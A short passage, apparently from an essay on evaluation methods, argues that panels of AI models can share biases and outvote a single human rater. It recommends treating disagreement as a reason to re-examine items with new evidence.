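It does show that human ratings can reveal a bias that models might share. Leading models already make many of the same mistakes, so a panel of models alone could mistake a shared bias for the truth. Adding one person may not be enough, because the calculation that gave the perfect tool too low a score beside two similar reviewers would do the same to a person beside two similar models. If the person gets only one vote, the models will outvote them. The company should instead treat the disagreement as a reason to re-examine the item, with evidence that neither side had the first time.
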